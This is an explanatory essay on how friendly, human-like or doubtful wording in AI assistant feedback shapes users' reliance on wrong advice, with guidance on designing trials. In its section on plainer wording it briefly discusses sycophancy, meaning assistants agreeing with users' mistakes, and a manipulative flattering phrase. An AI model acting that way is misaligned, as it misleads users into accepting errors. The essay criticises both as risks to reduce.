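One human-like phrase can make people rely on an assistant less. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers opened with doubt, expressed in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and in general terms for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

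The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers with no stated doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with general doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The questions had only two possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people gave the same answer as the AI 67% of the time if it expressed no doubt and 52% of the time if it expressed doubt in the first person. Compared with people who saw no doubt, those who saw first-person doubt did no worse when the AI was right and were significantly more accurate overall. But they still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

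General expressions of doubt ("It's not clear") did not significantly improve overall accuracy. That doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better, because the difference between those two groups wasn't significant either. The first-person version didn't make the system seem more human-like, but it made people less keen to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), so a company that judges wording by repeat use might remove a phrase that helps users.

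The experiment used answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. Today's assistants are usually right far more often, so unnecessary doubt does more harm. In the group that saw general doubt, stating it lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If those rates held for an assistant that is right on 80 tasks in 100, users who saw doubt on every answer would lose about nine right answers and gain about three.

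Expressing doubt is useful mainly when the answer is more likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Newer models may do better, but a team can check its own by comparing error rates for answers with and without expressed doubt. If the answers with doubt aren't wrong more often, the doubt doesn't help users tell which answers are less reliable.

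Numerical certainty values can't easily replace words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants saw certainty values with answers to medical questions, and several complained that they couldn't tell where the values came from. Some trusted the AI regardless. A specific doubt is easier to use than a number or the bare "I think" in the friendly correction, because it shows the user what to check. For the spreadsheet, an assistant could write, "I'm not sure row 13 belongs in this total. It's labelled 'deposit', and you may be getting that back."

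### Giving users something to check

An explanation can help users spot a mistake or make it more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied more on a language model's answers when it explained them, but relied less on wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. An explanation therefore protects users only if they have something to check it against.

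The user can quickly check the feedback "The range stops at B12" by clicking on the cell. "Your formula doesn't follow best practice" sounds just as knowledgeable, but the user has no quick way to check it.

Links to sources offer less protection than they seem to, because many people don't open them. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a source for about a third of the answers but said they had used the sources for about two-thirds. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it. An assistant that quotes the relevant line or highlights the cells it is referring to saves users from having to look for the evidence themselves, which most of them would not do.

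An even better check may be to let people see whether the advice worked. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to follow a good assistant and ignore a bad one only when they could see this. The finding fits the puzzle experiment described earlier, in which several misled teams stopped listening to the assistant and caught up. After correcting the formula, a spreadsheet assistant could add, "The total should now match your bank statement." If it doesn't, the user learns that the spreadsheet may still contain an error and that the assistant may be less reliable than it seemed.

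In many tasks, users never see a result that shows whether the assistant was right, or they see it too late. A user who asks whether a cover letter is persuasive may never find out why the employer rejected the application. In those cases, the assistant can ask for the user's judgement before giving its own, so that the user can compare the two. None of these experiments tested whether this reduces the effect of friendly wording, so a team would need to test it.

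### Plainer wording where errors are costly

The case for letting users check high-stakes advice is stronger than the case for removing its warmth. Yazan and colleagues found that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall change in trust in their experiment, and Cheng and colleagues found no clear effect of style on people's judgements in theirs. Plainer wording is still an easy precaution, and it seems reasonable for payroll, medication or anything else where accepting one error could do serious harm.

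A neutral tone can also lead users to reject correct advice. In the invented example, users of the neutral version rejected correct advice 12 times, compared with four times for the friendly version. If an assistant is almost always right and its users tend to ignore it, a neutral tone could do more harm than a friendly one.

A team should also address sycophancy before tone. If an assistant agrees with users' mistakes, a neutral tone may only make the agreement more believable. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 73% of people who got neutral agreement kept or strengthened their original opinion, compared with 68% of those who also got compliments. The groups were too small for that gap to mean much by itself, but it doesn't suggest that a neutral tone makes people more critical.

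Designers can start by removing phrases that encourage trust without giving a reason for it. The clearest example is "I'm sure about this one." Kim and colleagues warn that expressing confidence in the first person could increase over-reliance, just as expressing doubt in the first person reduced it. "You've got a great eye for detail, so you'll see I'm right" is worse, because it makes users feel that disagreeing means they weren't paying attention.

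An assistant checking a payroll sheet could write, "B14 leaves out row 13. If row 13 is a payment and not a subtotal, change the range to B2:B13. The total should then match the payroll report." This feedback is polite, and it lets the user know that the advice would be wrong if row 13 is a subtotal.

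## Testing a feedback style before release

Other people's experiments can help a team narrow its choice of wording, but the team needs a trial to learn how its own users will respond. In the trial, the team gives some users neutral feedback and others the human-like version, then compares the results.

1. **State the decision.** Write down which results would justify a release. For example, the team might release the friendly version if it makes users less annoyed and doesn't lower their test scores by three points or more.
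2. **Hold the information and the length constant.** Both versions should give the same errors, reasons and remedies in about the same number of words.
3. **Check that users notice the difference.** Show the versions to a separate small group and ask how friendly and how human-like each one seems.
4. **Randomise people, not messages.** Each person should get one style throughout. If classmates or colleagues would compare their feedback, randomise whole classes or teams, and allow for this in the sample size.
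5. **Plant some wrong advice.** Put it in practice tasks where it can't hurt anyone, and tell participants about it when the trial ends.
6. **Measure unaided work later.** Switch the assistant off and set new tasks, ideally a week or more after the last feedback.
7. **Fix the main outcome in advance.** Publish the plan before anyone takes part. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reporting randomised trials, asks for the registration date and for access to the analysis plan, so readers can tell whether the outcome changed later.

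### Making two versions that differ only in tone

The second step is easy to get wrong. The friendly messages that Alsaiari and colleagues tested were longer than the neutral ones (279 words against 191) and also ended by reminding students that their peers would review the work. If that reminder led a student to take more care, the effect came from the information in it rather than from the praise.

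In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People could therefore trust a long, friendly message because of its length alone.

For the spreadsheet correction, a team could put the same ten words inside two different frames:

- **Neutral:** "This is feedback on the totals in your sheet. B14 leaves out row 13. Change the range to B2:B13. The feedback on this sheet ends here."
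- **Friendly:** "Nice work so far, you are very nearly there! B14 leaves out row 13. Change the range to B2:B13. Keep going, you are doing really well!"

The friendly and neutral versions each have 26 words, and the remedy starts at the same point in both. Nobody would release the padded neutral version, so a third group should get only the ten-word correction. Comparing the two long versions shows the effect of tone, and comparing the two neutral ones shows the effect of the extra words. Comparing the friendly version with the short one shows the difference users would experience.

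If a language model writes the feedback, the team should generate each correction once and reuse it in every version. The missed-correction check described earlier will show whether the friendly version has lost any content.

### A confound in a sewing lesson

A confound is a second difference between groups that could explain the result. Murano and Sethi (2012), in *Anthropomorphic User Interface Feedback in a Sewing Context and Affordances*, taught 40 beginners two stitches. Half watched a video of a person sewing and explaining each step, and half read the same words next to still diagrams, so the groups differed in whether they saw moving images as well as whether they saw a person. Everyone then tried to sew five of each stitch. The video group got an average of 4.45 back stitches right, and the diagram group 1.1. For the harder chain stitch, everyone in the video group got all five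 right, while the diagram group averaged 1.5.

These differences are very large, but they can't show that the human presence helped, because Murano and Sethi were also testing affordances, which are features that help people see, understand or do something. They deliberately made the video good at this and the diagrams subtly worse, since still pictures don't show how one movement flows into the next. A video showing only the moving needle, with no person in view, might have taught the stitches just as well.

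Murano and Sethi planned to reverse the pairing next, comparing a human-like lesson that is hard to follow with an impersonal one that is easy. If the easy lesson did better again, clarity would matter more than human presence. But human presence might still improve a lesson that is already clear. Researchers would need to test all four combinations of clarity and human presence in one experiment to find out.

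Another early study had a similar problem. *Anthropomorphic Agents as a User Interface Paradigm* (Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, 2002) found that people's view of an on-screen helper depended strongly on the task and little on the helper's appearance. However, the helper volunteered opinions about what to pack for a trip but spoke only when asked in the text-editing task, a confound the researchers themselves pointed out. Their longer report, *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* (2002), quotes a review in which Dehn and van Mulken often attribute the lack of clear effects in this field to confounds.

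### Do users notice the difference?

A check can find a statistically significant difference between versions even when the difference is very small. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with eight versions of an AI adviser, each with a different combination of human or machine-like name, picture and tone. Tone had the largest effect, but the differences among all eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like the adviser seemed to people. A team that gets a result like this should make its versions more distinct before starting the trial.

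The check also makes a null result easier to interpret. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like design did not significantly raise ratings of human-likeness in Egypt, India or Japan. If trust doesn't change in those countries either, the design may have been too subtle to test whether human-likeness affects trust.

Users also have to read the feedback. In the study by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who got comments on their peer reviews typically submitted the review about 3.5 seconds later, whichever style of feedback they received. Nobody can read a paragraph of advice in that time, so its tone can hardly have affected the review.

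### Choosing what to measure

Catrambone and colleagues distinguish between how well people perform with an assistant, how much they like it, and whether they follow its advice. They ask how much liking matters if people work better with the assistant anyway, but note that liking may predict whether people keep using it. A team testing a feedback style needs to measure all three separately.

| Question | Measure | Misleading substitute |
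|---|---|---|
| Have users learned anything? | Scores on new work, later, without the assistant | The quality of work the assistant helped with |
| Is the finished work better? | Errors or quality, scored by someone who doesn't know the style | Users' opinion of their own work |
| Does the style save time? | Time until the work is correct | Time spent reading the feedback |
| How do users feel? | Separate questions on annoyance, shame, enjoyment and so on | One score for "positive emotion" |
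| Do users like the assistant? | Ratings, and whether they come back | Better scores, which people can get from a tool they dislike |
| Do users accept its mistakes? | Shares of wrong and right advice accepted | Ratings of trust |

Answering the last question requires both shares. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected 30.5% of an AI's advice, but more than two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right, so the rejection rate alone is not evidence of healthy scepticism.

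The team also has to decide how much wrong advice to plant. That experiment used 25%, and Yazan and colleagues used 50%. More errors give more data per person, but they make the assistant less like the real one and may make participants suspicious. Participants should have the same chance to discover mistakes as real users, since reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues depended on that chance. A trial of a coding assistant should therefore let people run their code.

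### Common faults in running a trial

Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and go along with it, often without meaning to. The sewing experiment could easily have produced them. The software prompted people to describe their feelings aloud to the experimenter, who sat in the room, took notes, and scored the stitches knowing which lesson each person had seen. The video group also heard "Good work you've just learned back stitch" during the sound check. A team can reduce demand effects by describing the trial only as a test of feedback, asking about feelings on a form, and leaving questions about human-likeness until last.

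Single-session tests mostly measure first impressions. The sewing experiment took about 25 minutes per person, and a joke that users enjoy at first may annoy them by the twentieth correction. Alsaiari and colleagues, who studied students using the feedback for weeks, suggest measuring emotions right after use and again three weeks later, and running a three-month survey.

Testing many outcomes makes it easy to find a significant result by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Murano and Sethi report 20 significant results and leave out the others for brevity, so readers can't tell how many outcomes they tested. Their differences in stitching are too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the ratings could be.

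Yazan and colleagues' results show why the choice of main outcome matters. They predicted that people would agree more with a chatbot's answers if it was warm. Across all answers, the increase was not significant (p = 0.077). It was significant for wrong answers (p = 0.030) but not for right ones (p = 0.057), although the two estimates were almost the same size. Warmth may have increased agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong. That is still a risk, but a team that had chosen agreement with all answers as its main outcome would have had to report a null result.

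Survey dropout can create a false difference between groups even when equal numbers reply in each. Suppose half the users in both groups are annoyed and rate their annoyance at 4, while the rest rate it at 2. The true average is 3 in both groups. In the neutral group, a quarter of the annoyed users and a quarter of the others reply, so the survey average is also 3. In the friendly group, 15% of the annoyed users and 35% of the others reply, perhaps because the annoyed ones have stopped opening cheerful messages. A quarter of the group still replies, but the survey average is 2.6.

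Alsaiari and colleagues' emotion survey received 49 replies from the neutral group and 54 from the friendly group. These similar numbers are little reassurance that the drop in anger was real. Showing everyone a single question in the product after the feedback would probably get more replies than a 41-item survey.

### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

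n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. A team needs about 393 people per group to detect a d of 0.2, and about 64 to detect a d of 0.5, after a small correction for estimating the standard deviation.

The same formula gives the smallest effect an existing study could reliably detect. Two groups of 190, about the size of Alsaiari and colleagues' groups, can detect a d of about 0.29. Two groups of 56, as in Tang and colleagues' overall comparison of spoken praise with no praise, can detect a d of about 0.53.

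Many studies are much smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Two groups of ten can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.3 or larger. *Bloom* (2025), which tested a language model in a behaviour-change app, had 54 participants and reports that it would have needed at least 352 to detect a difference of d = 0.3 between versions.

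Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests planning for an effect size of d = 0.4 when no better estimate is available. This takes 100 people per group if each person tries one version, or 52 people in total if everyone tries both. Having everyone try both rarely suits feedback, because people can't unlearn what the first version taught them, and neutral wording may seem cold after friendly wording.

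A team can't get the effect size from a small pilot either. Brysbaert describes studies comparing the vocabulary of older and younger adults. Those with about 20 people gave effect sizes ranging from d = −1.5 to d = 2.5. A pilot is useful for finding broken links and confusing instructions, but a team should base its sample size on the smallest effect that would change its decision.

Teams often also want to know whether a feedback style affects beginners and experts differently. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

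### What a null result can exclude

A test can find no significant difference even when a real difference exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result alone. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), giving AI advisers photos, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions, but only about 30 people per task saw the human-like advisers. A comparison of two groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.74 or larger, so the human-like version could have helped or harmed decisions considerably without producing a significant result.

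An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The team must first choose the smallest difference that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale is the point at which patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better". The maker of an AI tutor could ask teachers how large a drop in marks they would accept for happier pupils.

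The team then runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss of that size and one against a gain. If both are significant, the true difference is probably too small to matter. In practice, the team can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. To show that friendlier wording does no harm, the team needs only the test against a loss, because a gain would be acceptable.

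Ruling out small effects takes many people. If the versions are equally good, a study with 80% power needs 191 people per group to rule out a d of 0.3 in either direction, and 429 to rule out 0.2, according to Lakens. Ruling out only a loss of the same size takes about 138 and 310 people per group.

Alsaiari and colleagues conclude that praise improved students' feelings "without compromising work quality", but they did not run such a test. A rough one is possible from their figures. Quality averaged 4.08 with extra praise and 4.11 without, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. They compared 1,495 pieces of work, but these came from only 381 students, and one student's pieces probably resemble each other. Counting students instead of pieces is more cautious, and gives a 90% interval from a loss of about 0.13 points (d of 0.22) to a gain of 0.07. This excludes larger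 losses, which is good support for their conclusion as long as a loss smaller than 0.13 points wouldn't matter.

### An invented trial and three release decisions

Suppose a team randomly assigns 900 people to neutral or friendly feedback, 450 to each, for four weeks. Everyone gets 20 pieces of advice on practice tasks, of which four are wrong, and takes an unaided test a week later. (All the results are invented.)

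| Outcome | Neutral | Friendly | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.3 (−0.4 to −0.2) |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.2 | +0.3 (+0.2 to +0.4) |
| Unaided test score (out of 100) | 70.0 | 69.6 | −0.4 (−2.4 to +1.6) |
| Minutes per task | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 87% | +2 points (0 to +4) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 48% | +8 points (+4 to +12) |

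Users are less annoyed with the friendly wording, and their scores hardly change. The team had decided that a loss of three points would matter, and the whole interval for the change in scores lies above −3, which rules out a loss that large. But the friendly wording also leads people to accept more wrong advice, which neither a satisfaction survey nor an exam would have detected.

Suppose three companies get exactly these results from trials of their own products. Before starting, each company set a limit on how much acceptance of wrong advice could rise. A version must meet all of a company's conditions to be released, so checking several conditions doesn't give a bad version extra chances to pass.

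The company with the tutor set its limit at 15 points. It could set the limit that high because the unaided test measures most of the harm directly. Students who had learned the wrong thing would score lower on it. The interval ends at 12 points, so the tutor passes and the company can release the friendly version. It should first check the test questions on the four topics with planted errors separately, because a loss there might not show in the overall average.

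The company with the coding assistant set its limit at 10 points. The interval runs from 4 to 12, so it's unclear from the trial whether the rise is acceptable. Halving the interval's width would take about 1,800 people per group, and the answer could still be unclear. A better trial would let developers run their usual automated tests and count only the errors left in the finished code, because a wrong variable name that stops the program takes a minute to fix, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company should keep the neutral version as the default until it has those results.

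The medical information tool fails because its limit was 2 points and even the lowest plausible rise is 4. Its designers might object that friendly wording also made people accept more correct advice, and that a real medical tool would be correct far more often than the one in the trial. If it were correct 95% of the time and people responded the same way, they would accept 19,000 more correct answers and 4,000 more wrong ones per million answers given.

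That is a reasonable objection, but the gain is less certain than the harm. The interval for right advice starts at zero, while the interval for wrong advice starts well above it. Believing wrong advice can also be more serious than ignoring good advice. Someone who ignores advice to rest a sprained ankle may limp for another week, whereas someone who believes that chest pain can wait may die. The company should keep the neutral wording for medical answers, but it could still use the friendly wording for appointment reminders, which contain no diagnosis.
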